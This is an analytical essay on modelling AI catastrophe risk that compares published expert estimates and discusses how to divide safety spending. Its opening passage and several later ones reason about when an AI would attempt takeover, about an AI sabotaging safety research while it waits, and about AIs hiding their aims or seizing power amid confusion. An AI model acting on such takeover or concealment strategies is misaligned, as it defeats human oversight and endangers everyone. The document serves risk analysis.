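It isn't clear that AIs would make this calculation well, and two other readers disagree about it. One thinks that some of the first systems able to take over would try too early and others would wait too long, whatever the odds. The other expects any system with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity to behave quite rationally. Risky early attempts therefore seem most likely from erratic systems, or from systems whose developers leave them no acceptable alternative. A calculating system with some hope of influencing its successors would have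 more reason to wait.

An AI that gambles on an early takeover adds hazard to the risk curve before a competent takeover is feasible. If the attempt fails but kills millions of people, it belongs to the reckless-agent scenario, since the AI had no workable plan. If it fails harmlessly, it may reveal the danger in time for people to respond. An AI that waits gives no such warning, and if it sabotages safety research while it waits, it also raises the hazard from later systems.

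### Disasters that humanity survives

The first-cause formula counts only the first catastrophe, but humanity could recover from some catastrophes and then face another. In the worked example, if reckless-agent catastrophes were always survivable and changed nothing else, the probability that people lose control through takeover by 2040 would rise from 20.3% to 21.9%.

A disaster on that scale would presumably change a good deal. The simplest way to represent its effect is to multiply the later hazards by a factor m:

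hazard after the disaster = m × hazard before it

Suppose a survivable disaster multiplies later hazards by m. If H is the cumulative hazard that would otherwise build up between the disaster and the deadline, the probability of a later catastrophe is 1 − exp(−mH). For example, suppose the disaster happens at the start of 2032 in the fast world. At 8% a year, the cumulative hazard over the remaining eight years is 0.64, so the chance of a further catastrophe by 2040 would be 47% if the disaster left the hazards unchanged. If it halves them (m = 0.5), the chance falls to 27%. If it doubles them (m = 2), the chance rises to 72%.

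A disaster could lower later hazards by showing people that the danger is real. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gives a 50% chance of a "warning shot", an AI disaster or near-disaster that scares people as much as the 11 September attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic, before the point of no return. He also gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree on a well-designed pause in AI development before then, and a warning shot is one thing that could lead them to do so. He thinks a good pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

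This doesn't lower his overall probability of doom much, partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger. But postponement affects a risk curve, since a 20-year pause starting in 2032 could greatly reduce the probability of catastrophe by 2040 even if the danger returned in full afterwards.

A disaster could also raise later hazards. It might destroy infrastructure, weaken governments or make people trust one another less, all of which would make it harder to agree on restrictions. A misaligned AI might use the confusion to seize power. Companies might also train away the visible misbehaviour without correcting its cause, leaving systems that hide their aims better. People would then see fewer warnings even though the danger had not fallen.

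The factor can differ between threats. Suppose new restrictions halve the hazards from reckless agents and takeover, but the emergency leads governments to hand so many decisions to AI that the hazard of disempowerment doubles. In the fast world, the total hazard then falls only from 8% to 7% a year.

A small accident may have no effect, because companies can dismiss it as an ordinary bug. If a pause follows a warning shot, it may be only part of the reason for later safety. Alexander thinks pauses are more likely in worlds with slower AI progress and more warning shots, where alignment would also have a better chance of succeeding without a pause.

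A forecaster should check whether the original hazard rates already account for people's reactions before applying a factor of this kind. If an expert gave takeover a 5% chance per year on the assumption that governments will respond sensibly to earlier disasters, lowering that figure after a disaster counts the response twice.

### Is gradual disempowerment too slow to happen first?

Gradual disempowerment takes time, so a faster threat might well overtake it. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander gives a median estimate of ten years from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that actually does half of them. From the same starting point, his median is only four years to AI clearly smarter than the greatest human geniuses in most fields. By these estimates, superhuman AI would probably arrive while society is still adopting AI of roughly human ability.

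The worked example probably understates this effect. In the fast world, competition from the other threats reduces the probability of disempowerment by 2040 from 19.7% (stand-alone) to 15.0% (first-cause). But the example assumes a constant hazard, which is too high in the first years. If the hazard rose steadily from zero in 2029 and reached the same cumulative total by 2040, the first-cause probability would be 13.4%. The stand-alone probability would still be 19.7%, since only the timing would change.

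Superhuman AI could also speed up disempowerment, which might then catch up with faster threats. Alexander notes that a sufficiently capable AI could organise its own adoption, for example by installing itself in a company's systems and training the staff.

Even if takeover comes first, partial disempowerment may have made it easier. Singpurwalla describes an engineering model that fits this case quite well. A machine part slowly wears out and fails if the wear reaches a limit. A sudden shock can also destroy the part at any time, and becomes more likely as the wear accumulates. For AI, the wear would be the control people have already given up, the limit would be the point of no return, and the shock would be a takeover.

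Suppose that growing dependence on AI gradually doubles the hazard of takeover in the fast world, from 5% a year in 2030 to 10% in 2040. Compared with a constant 5% hazard, this raises the cumulative hazard of takeover over the decade from 0.5 to 0.75, and its probability, leaving aside catastrophes from other causes, from 39.3% to 52.8%. Much of the harm done by disempowerment would then be counted as takeover. The stand-alone probability of takeover would also be hard to interpret, because a world with no gradual loss of control would have a lower hazard of takeover too.

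Gradual disempowerment could also make takeover less likely. An AI that is steadily gaining influence through business and politics has less to gain from a violent attempt, and more to lose if it fails. But that influence could also give AI systems the means to seize power, so the net effect depends on whether the added means outweigh the weaker motive.

### Would a safe superintelligence end the danger?

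Some good outcomes could also preempt later catastrophes. If the first AI far more capable than people were safe, it might help align its successors, as Gan suggests, and stop dangerous rivals. In the future that Alexander considers most typical, people trust the first superintelligences to do alignment research, and these AIs solve what remains of the problem.

In the arithmetic, such an event acts like another competing cause, except that nobody is harmed. If the total hazard is h a year and a safe superintelligence that ends the danger arrives at a rate of g a year, the probability that catastrophe eventually comes first is

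h / (h + g)

Suppose that in the fast world, a safe superintelligence arrives at a rate of 4% a year from 2030, while the hazard stays at 8%. The probability of catastrophe by 2040 falls from 57.3% to 49.2%. There is a 22.2% chance that the danger has ended by then and a 28.7% chance that it continues. The long-run effect is larger. If the example's hazards continued forever, the probability of catastrophe would approach 100%, but because the danger may end, it levels off at about 68%.

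The assumption that one safe system would end all danger may not hold. The system might be confined to one company or country while others trained less safe ones, or a group of people might use it to seize power. Astral Codex Ten adds a 30% chance of some other permanent loss of human potential even if the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity. That figure includes AI aligned to a regime with abhorrent values, as well as disasters on the way to superintelligence, so only part of it concerns misalignment.

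Gradual disempowerment is the hardest threat to rule out in this way, because it could happen even with well-aligned AI. A safe superintelligence could warn people that they were losing control, but they might still prefer to let it make their decisions. If a safe superintelligence's arrival ended the other two hazards in the fast world and left disempowerment at 2% a year, the total hazard would fall by three quarters, but the cumulative risk would keep rising.

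## What do published estimates include, and can they be compared?

Probabilities of AI catastrophe published in 2026 range from under 0.1% to about 50%, with a few higher. Part of this spread is real disagreement, but much of it comes from people answering different questions. Two estimates are directly comparable only if they use the same endpoint (what counts as a catastrophe), threats, deadline and condition (such as "if AI progress is rapid"). Hardly any two published estimates match on all four.

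### A survey of experts on mass deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) presents the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. LEAP is a recurring survey of AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. In the survey, an AI-related disaster was a catastrophe if it killed more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years.

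| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the difference in risk between the two as roughly fivefold. That fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100, but the difference by 2030 is more than twelvefold.

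Neither row is an overall forecast. Someone who accepted both rows and gave the rapid scenario a 60% chance and the slow one 40% would estimate a 6.8% probability of catastrophe by 2100. Someone who shared the AI Futures Project's November view of AI progress would give almost all the weight to the second row.

This endpoint leaves out a takeover in which nearly everyone survives, as well as gradual disempowerment unless mass deaths follow. But it doesn't require misalignment, so it presumably includes people who use AI to make weapons. It can also date a catastrophe later than a risk curve based on the point of no return. If people lost control in 2047 and died in 2055, the catastrophe would fall after 2050 under the survey's definition.

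The same survey asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If such an event happens, experts thought there was a 25% chance it would come by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these by 62% gives overall chances of about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. The survey question is the closest published match to the reckless-agents scenario, but it isn't a close one, since one bad transport accident could meet the threshold.

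### Why the medians need not add up

Experts also estimated the chance of a catastrophe of the larger size from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. The experts' median for all other causes may not be 5%, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the individual differences. The following example shows this with three invented respondents whose AI and non-AI catastrophes never occur in the same future.

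| | AI | Other causes | Any cause | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent A | 1% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| Respondent B | 10% | 2% | 12% | 83% |
| Respondent C | 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| **Median** | **10%** | **9%** | **12%** | **50%** |

Each respondent's estimates for AI and other causes add up to their estimate for any cause, but the medians for AI and other causes sum to 19% rather than the 12% median for any cause, because each median can come from a different person. For the same reason, dividing the median for AI by the median for any cause gives 83%, although respondents' median figure for AI's share of the total risk is 50%. Averages would add up, but a single extreme answer can change an average a lot.

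The Forecasting Research Institute therefore calculated each respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk and took the median, which was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. The 67% happens to equal 10 divided by 15, but it didn't have to.

Even when both estimates come from the same person, subtracting the probability of an AI catastrophe from the probability of a catastrophe from any cause gives only a minimum for the other causes. If someone estimates 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, the probability that other causes produce a catastrophe, whether or not AI also causes one, could be anywhere from 5% to 15%, because both kinds might occur.

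Respondents disagreed about whether a catastrophe without AI is possible. Those who attributed a high share of the risk to AI argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a lower share thought the main non-AI routes were substantial risks.

This is partly a dispute about labels. If a state uses AI to help design a virus that kills a billion people, whether this counts as an AI catastrophe affects the split but not the 15%. Under the but-for test, it would count only if the state could not have made the virus without AI. The entanglement argument also matters for estimates of risk from misaligned AI, because the more a forecaster counts wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes on the grounds that AI played some part in them, the less readers can infer about misalignment from the 67%.

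### Twenty-four risks, rated separately

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger set of estimates, from a survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. It covered 24 risks over the five years to late 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

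The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest estimates were 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The estimate for AI misalignment was about 17%. With pragmatic, cost-effective safety measures, the estimates fell to 9% for misalignment and 12% for dangerous capabilities.

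The 24 probabilities add up to at least 210%. The 2021 scenario survey avoided sums above 100% by making respondents divide a fixed total. The independence rule would put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 89% or more, but it isn't much better than adding here. Saeri and colleagues did not assess the joint probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap by definition. An AI that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and "dangerous capabilities" explicitly covers harm from misaligned systems. Each expert also gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise, so the figures for different risks come from different groups of experts.

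Without assumptions about overlap, the figures imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe is 21.5% or more. This minimum depends heavily on the endpoint. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave a 0.01–0.35% chance of a catastrophe that kills about 800 million people by 2030.

A looser endpoint may not explain the whole gap. The LEAP experts gave about a 16% chance of an AI event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2031. The Delphi experts gave about the same probability to misalignment alone, though their endpoint, which includes intangible harm, requires far more deaths. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which a few very worried experts can pull upwards, while LEAP reports medians. Asking about 24 risks one at a time may also raise people's estimates, as listing causes of death did in Tversky and Koehler's experiments.

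### Alexander's 44%

Scott Alexander's estimates on Astral Codex Ten, published in June 2026, separate the question of how soon AI becomes dangerous from the question of how it turns out. He gives a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he gives a 30% chance that humanity permanently loses much of its potential in some other way. Treating a wish to eliminate humanity as success, since people could no longer stop it, the total is

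0.20 + (1 − 0.20) × 0.30 = 0.44

The 30% applies only to the remaining 80% of futures, so no future counts twice. Alexander's own "p(doom)", the popular shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, is 20%. Readers could therefore quote him at either 20% or 44% and be accurate about some part of his view.

Only part of the extra 24 percentage points concerns misaligned AI, since they also cover abhorrent regimes, nuclear war and bioweapons. Alexander doesn't say how much, so his figure for misaligned AI could be anywhere between 20% and 44%. If his estimate includes gradual disempowerment by AIs that wish people no harm, it is counted in those 24 points.

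The 20% is also conditional on companies pursuing safety as much as they do now. Alexander would raise it to 50% if they did only what ordinary commercial incentives encourage.

None of these figures has a date. To get one, a forecaster has to combine them with Alexander's timeline, which has two stages.

| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | by 2027 | by 2034 | by 2045 |
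| Time from then to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Each row divides the possibilities into four equally likely ranges. If the two stages are independent, these ranges form sixteen equally likely combinations. In five of them, the point of no return certainly comes by the end of 2050, for example if the first stage ends by 2034 and the second takes under ten years. In another six it might come by then, and in the last five it can't. So the probability of passing the point of no return by the end of 2050 is between 31% and 69%.

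Adding the two medians gives 2044. The combined median could be later than that but not earlier, because at most eight of the sixteen combinations reach the point of no return by 2044.

Multiplying the 44% by 31% and 69% gives a 14–30% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and doing the same with the 20% gives 6–14%. This assumes the danger is the same whenever the point comes. Alexander thinks alignment has better prospects if progress is slow, so the risk is probably higher than 20% if the point comes early. His timeline also assumes no nuclear war and no international pause, even though he gives a good pause a 40% chance.

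### Christiano's figures, 2023 and 2026

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent a standard method for training chatbots, has published more estimates than almost anyone, with several different endpoints. In 2023 he put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, of which 15 points came from AI that people build and 7 from later AI that those systems build. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. That consisted of

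- 22 points for AI takeover
- 9 points for extinction without a takeover, for example through a more destructive war
- 15 points for everything else, such as a permanent dystopia

Christiano thought most people would die in about half of the takeovers. He said his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI would be more like 50% without any effort to avoid one. These are historical estimates, and like Alexander's, they are not tied to calendar dates, because Christiano's ten years begin when AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete.

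Christiano's 2026 estimates do have deadlines. The first appeared in September in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and he gave the others in November, in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto and on a podcast.

| Date in 2026 | Endpoint | Condition | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | None | 4% in one year, 15% in three |
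| November, lectures | AI takeover | Development as fast as possible | About 50% in three years |
| November, lectures | Normal life becomes impossible because of misaligned AI | None stated | Maybe 20% in one year |
| November, podcast | AI takeover | None | Nearer 10% than 1% in one year |
| November, podcast | AI takeover | No precautions that slow developers much | Significantly over 10% in one year |

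The podcast figures come from *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for OpenAI.

News reports put the 10% and the 50% side by side, but they are not two points on one risk curve. The 10% allows for whatever precautions Christiano expects, while the 50% supposes that there are hardly any. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) notes that the longer-term figure is conditional, but gives the condition as AI companies failing to take proactive steps. Christiano's own version, quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, was stronger: building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". A company that tested its models carefully but never slowed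 down would fall between the two conditions.

According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), Christiano said in the lectures that he hoped government intervention would bring the three-year risk below 50%, but he gave no number for that case. So his September estimate of 15% has no direct counterpart in November.

His one-year estimate apparently rose from 4% to 10% in two months. Some of that is probably a real change of mind, since Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. But "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" only compares orders of magnitude, and it also fits his earlier estimate, because 4% is closer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio.

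Christiano's 20% figure covers a wider range of outcomes. Wilkins quotes him as including people who are dead, enslaved or affected by collateral damage. That might cover a disaster caused by reckless agents, but subtracting his 10% for takeover would not give a reliable estimate of the risk from such agents, because both figures are rough and he gave them on different occasions.

*AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that he also told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason most of them would die. This is a claim about which cause of death is most likely over a lifetime, so the probability could be below 50%. For example, if heart disease, cancer and every other cause each had a probability of at most 25%, an AI accident would be the most likely cause at 26%.

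### Deaths, extinction and loss of control

The choice of endpoint can change both the individual estimates and the size of the disagreement between them. In an older Forecasting Research Institute study, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people with opposing views tried to find out why they disagreed. The worried participants gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the human population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

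One AI safety researcher objected that this covered only about a quarter of the takeover catastrophes he expected. He thought an economy run by AI would probably boom, and the AIs would probably keep some people alive. The institute had also asked about the chance that more than 60% of people would die within five years. The median answer was 1% among the sceptics and 32% in the other group. The ratio between the two groups was therefore 32 on this question, down from about 170, mainly because the sceptics' estimate was much higher.

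A forecaster can convert an estimate for one endpoint to another by guessing how often a takeover leads to deaths. Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that an AI takeover would kill half of the people alive on average, with about a 25% chance of extinction. By that guess, a 20% chance of takeover means about a 5% chance of extinction.

Converting estimates to the same endpoint can show whether a disagreement is real. Suppose that every AI catastrophe in LEAP's rapid scenario came from a takeover, and that half of all takeovers killed enough people to count as catastrophes. The median expert's 5% by 2050 would then imply a 10% chance of takeover by 2050. If anything, that figure is too high, because some of LEAP's catastrophes presumably involve no takeover. Christiano gave 15% for the next three years alone, without assuming rapid progress. Different endpoints therefore don't explain the gap, and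 Christiano is much more worried than the median expert in the survey.

### Other estimates from 2026

Scribner (2026) reports in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave a p(doom) of 10–20% in August, but added that anyone estimating such probabilities is making a wild guess. Scribner also lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. These figures have no deadline, and some people use p(doom) to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilization or loss of control. Nobody can place the figures on a risk curve without first asking each person which outcome and time period they meant.

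According to Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts "Plan A", a proposal to slow AI development under international supervision. This condition is unusually demanding, and the plan's authors put the chance of it, or something like it, happening at 5–20%. Futures with Plan A therefore contribute only about 1 to 3 percentage points to the total risk. The rest depends on the other 80–95% of futures, which the 15% estimate doesn't cover.

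Two estimates cover a decade. Hubinger's figure for human extinction is more than 10%. EconoTimes also cites Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, who puts the risk of AI killing humanity at one in three.

In a February survey, 59 people who work on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their average was 34%. The question did not mention AI, and respondents interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One did not count futures in which people's considered preferences still had a major influence. The respondents had chosen to work on these risks, so they were probably more worried than most experts.

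### Converting to yearly hazards

A probability p over T years corresponds to an average hazard of

−ln(1 − p) / T

This puts estimates with different deadlines on one scale. The table treats "by 2100" as the end of that year.

| Estimate | Endpoint | Condition | Probability | Average yearly hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die | Slow progress | 2% by 2100 | 0.03% |
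| Forecasting Research Institute | Over 10% of people die | Rapid progress | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| February survey | Extinction or disempowerment | None | 25% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Hubinger | Extinction | None stated | Over 10% in 10 years | Over 1.1% |
| Saeri and colleagues, misalignment only | A million deaths, $100 billion or similar | Business as usual | 17% in 5 years | 3.7% |
| Turner | Extinction | None stated | 33% in 10 years | 4.1% |
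| Christiano, September | Irreversible loss of control | None | 15% in 3 years | 5.4% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | None | 10% in 1 year | 10.5% |
| Christiano, November | Takeover | Fastest development | 50% in 3 years | 23% |

The worked example's 42.7% risk by the start of 2040 corresponds to an average hazard rate of 4.3% a year from 2027. Spreading the AI Futures Project's illustrative 75% over Gan's 18-month takeoff would give a hazard rate of 92% a year.

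The hazards in the table differ by a factor of more than 800, which overstates the disagreement. An average over 75 years includes long periods in which the forecaster may expect little danger. If all of LEAP's 10% fell within one five-year period, the hazard during those years would be 2.1% a year, fifteen times the average. One forecaster could therefore give a hazard for the next three years that differs greatly from their average for the rest of the century.

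Extrapolating an annual estimate to later years is just as risky. Christiano's 10.5% a year, continued for a decade, would give about a two-in-three chance of takeover, but he has made no such forecast. The annual risk could rise as AI improves or fall if the world slows development.

Forecasts for several dates give more information about how risk changes over time. Christiano's September estimates of 4% for the first year and 15% for all three years imply a hazard of 4.1% in the first year and 6.1% a year in the next two. These hazards can be compared because the endpoint and condition stay the same. The same calculation with the November estimates of 10% and 50% would give 10.5% and then 29% a year. Some of that increase may be real, since Christiano places much of the three-year risk after the first year, but some comes from the change of condition.

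The median forecasts for 2050 and 2100 in LEAP's rapid scenario imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% a year from then until 2100. The two medians may not describe any one expert's view, so these rates don't necessarily mean that the experts expect the annual risk to halve.

### Where gradual disempowerment is missing

Estimates limited to extinction or mass deaths, such as those from LEAP, Hubinger and Turner, exclude any disempowerment that leaves people alive. The adversarial collaboration also excludes such disempowerment, because a society could lose all influence over its future while its economy grew.

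Christiano defines takeover more broadly. According to Wells, he means any situation in which AI systems pursuing goals are in control and nobody can stop them, however that came about. A gradual loss of control could therefore qualify, but it would affect Christiano's estimates only if it were nearly complete within one to three years, so in practice the estimates are about sudden takeover.

The Delphi study covers related problems, such as concentration of power, but its deadline is also short. The February survey explicitly includes permanent disempowerment but combines it with extinction, so nobody can tell how much of the estimate comes from disempowerment alone.

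The omission could be large. In the worked example, removing gradual disempowerment lowers the total for 2040 by 9.8 percentage points.

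## How should a combined curve be used?

A combined curve can help people decide which threats to work on, how much to spend on each and how soon to act. These decisions depend on how much each threat contributes to the total risk. There are three ways to measure that contribution, and they give different numbers.

### Three measures of a threat's contribution

The table gives the worked example's figures for all three measures. For instance, if reckless agents stopped being a threat and nothing else changed, the total would fall from 42.7% to 35.5%, a drop of 7.1 points before rounding.

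| By the start of 2040 | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone probability | 11.3% | 15.5% | 24.4% | 51.3% |
| First-cause probability | 9.8% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 42.7% |
| Fall in the total without this threat | 7.1 points | 9.8 points | 17.6 points | 34.6 points |

The measures differ because in some futures more than one threat would strike by 2040.

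A government deciding whether to pay for a safeguard should look at how much it would lower the total risk. Emergency planners have more use for first-cause probabilities, which show what kind of catastrophe they are most likely to face first. Stand-alone probabilities are best for comparing two experts' views of the same threat, because they don't depend on what either expert thinks about the other threats. They also suit a team that wants to know how much its own problem would matter if everyone else solved theirs.

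A forecaster can measure the effect of removing a cause in the same way. In *The precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. According to *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of readers' notes, he guesses that about a tenth of this risk would disappear if the great powers were certain not to go to war. War between them therefore contributes more than a percentage point to the total risk, even if it rarely destroys humanity directly.

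Removing a shared cause can lower total risk more than removing any single threat. In the version of the worked example with low-hazard and high-hazard worlds, eliminating takeover lowers the total by 13.3 points, from 36.3% to 23.0%. Turning every high-hazard world into a low-hazard one lowers it by 25.3 points, but this would be very hard because it means making alignment easy and governments competent everywhere.

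### Why removing one risk is worth more when the others are small

An appendix to Ord's book deals with how risks combine. If the risks are independent, removing one of them lowers the total by

probability of that risk × chance of avoiding all the others

Suppose there are two independent risks and people can eliminate one that has a probability of 10%. If the other also has a probability of 10%, the total risk falls by 9 points. If the other has a probability of 90%, the total risk falls by only 1 point, because humanity would probably not have survived anyway.

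The worked example shows the same effect. Removing reckless agents lowers the total by 7.1 points while both other threats exist, 9.5 points if takeover is already gone, and 11.3 points if disempowerment is gone too. Progress on takeover therefore strengthens the case for working on reckless agents.

The formula also gives large risks more weight than their probabilities suggest. If two independent risks have probabilities of 20% and 60%, removing the larger one lowers the total by six times as much as removing the smaller one, although it is only three times as likely.

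Dependence between the risks changes these figures. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice* describes a check that assumes the risks are first independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated. For risks of 20% and 60%, the check gives the following results.

| How the two risks are related | Total | Fall without the 20% risk | Fall without the 60% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
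| They never occur in the same future | 80% | 20 points | 60 points |
| Independent | 68% | 8 points | 48 points |
| The smaller occurs only where the larger does | 60% | 0 points | 40 points |

When the risks are strongly correlated, the larger one accounts for a disproportionate share of the total, as *A critique of The Precipice* notes in summarising Ord's argument. Ord expects some positive correlation between most pairs of risks. In the version of the worked example with low-hazard and high-hazard worlds, removing reckless agents lowers the total by 5.5 points. The reduction would be 7.3 points if the threats were independent and had the same stand-alone probabilities.

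Work on the smaller risk can still be useful despite the zero in the table. It would help as soon as someone had dealt with the larger risk, and it might reduce both risks if they share a cause.

### How people divide a budget between risks

Ord recommends that the world spend on each risk in proportion to its contribution to the total when the risks are equally easy to reduce, or when nobody knows which is easier. *A critique of The Precipice* points out that the book doesn't justify this rule, and that its apparent source offers it only as a conjecture. In the worked example, how contribution is measured hardly affects the split, with reckless agents getting between 21% and 23% of the budget and takeover between 47% and 51%.

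When the costs are known, there is an exact answer. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, derive it for independent risks. Let sᵢ be the chance of surviving risk i, aᵢ the amount by which spending one unit of money raises that chance, and vᵢ the amount spent. The aim is to maximise the product

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Spending a little more on risk i raises the whole product by a fraction aᵢ/sᵢ. Money should therefore go first to the risk with the lowest ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, which Elga and colleagues call the risk's "complacency". Once spending has raised that ratio to the level of the next lowest, the two risks should share the money.

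For example, suppose humanity has a 30% chance of surviving one risk and a 50% chance of surviving another, and that spending all of a $100 million budget on either risk would raise the chance of surviving it by 40 percentage points. The best split is $75 million on the first and $25 million on the second. Both chances rise to 60%, so the chance of surviving both is 36%. An equal split gives 35%.

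Elga and colleagues tested whether people do this. In the first experiment, 783 American adults recruited online played the director of an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Each solved six problems drawn from a set of 120, dividing a hypothetical $100 million among efforts to prevent three independent disasters. They saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability.

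The participants rightly gave more money to risks that were cheap to reduce. But they spread their money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters humanity was least likely to survive. On a measure of evenness that runs from 0 for spending everything on one disaster to 1.10 for an equal split, their allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83. Some of that difference may come from averaging across participants, since a group's combined spending can look even when each person favors a different disaster.

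Stronger evidence comes from a simple formula that Elga and colleagues fitted to the choices. It gives one weight to the chance of survival and another to how easily money can raise that chance. The weights that fit the best allocations are 3.63 and 2.98, while those that fit the participants' allocations are 0.97 and 2.39. Participants therefore responded reasonably well to cost-effectiveness but much too weakly to the size of the risk.

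A second experiment, with 1,289 other participants, described the same problems in terms of avoiding disaster. Some participants also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply the chance of avoiding each disaster, which is nearly the answer. Neither change helped. Elga and colleagues therefore suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, rather than having them compare projects one at a time.

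A reader on the EA Forum, a discussion site about effective altruism, objected that the problems were unrealistic. In one of them, the disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of avoiding all three was under 0.1%. If every risk is 10% or less, reductions in different risks nearly add up, and one can spend the money where it removes the most percentage points.

Elga largely agreed. If humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement to the first chance is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. If the first chance is 80%, the improvement to it is worth about 24% more. Ord also acknowledges in his appendix that the effect is small when the risks are small.

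How much this matters for AI depends on how likely one thinks the catastrophes are. With the worked example's stand-alone probabilities, and assuming independence, taking one point off the risk of takeover is worth 17% more than taking one point off the risk from reckless agents. Errors in estimating what a project will achieve are probably much larger than that. But for someone who gives takeover 75% and reckless agents 10%, the point off takeover is worth 3.6 times as much.

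A low risk can also add up to a high one when it is repeated. In the experiment in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, participants played 100 rounds with extinction risks of 2.5%, 5% and 10% per round, and lost their accumulated bonus if extinction occurred. Even if the risk were 2.5% in every round, a participant who did nothing to reduce it would have only an 8% chance of surviving all 100.

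Spreading money more evenly than the formula recommends can also be reasonable. Elga and colleagues assumed, and told participants, that each dollar spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount. Real projects usually have diminishing returns, because the best researchers and the easiest fixes come first. The participants were members of the public, so policymakers might do better or worse.

### Timing as well as size

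As with stand-alone probabilities, the ranking of the worked example's first-cause probabilities depends on the date.

| By the start of | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% | **2.9%** |
| 2035 | 6.3% | 5.8% | 9.8% | **22.0%** |
| 2040 | 9.8% | 12.7% | 20.3% | **42.7%** |

Reckless agents cause two thirds of the catastrophes before 2030 but less than a quarter of those before 2040. A government that plans three years ahead would concentrate on reckless agents, while one that plans for 2040 would give takeover the most attention. Elga and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to the most imminent risks regardless of how probable they are, though they did not test this.

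An early threat leaves less time to prepare. Suppose a safeguard eliminates a threat, but only once the safeguard is ready. The table shows how much this would lower the 2040 total.

| Safeguard ready by the start of | Reckless agents | Gradual disempowerment | Sudden takeover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 7.1 points | 9.8 points | 17.6 points |
| 2030 | 6.0 points | 9.3 points | 17.6 points |
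| 2035 | 2.9 points | 6.0 points | 9.9 points |

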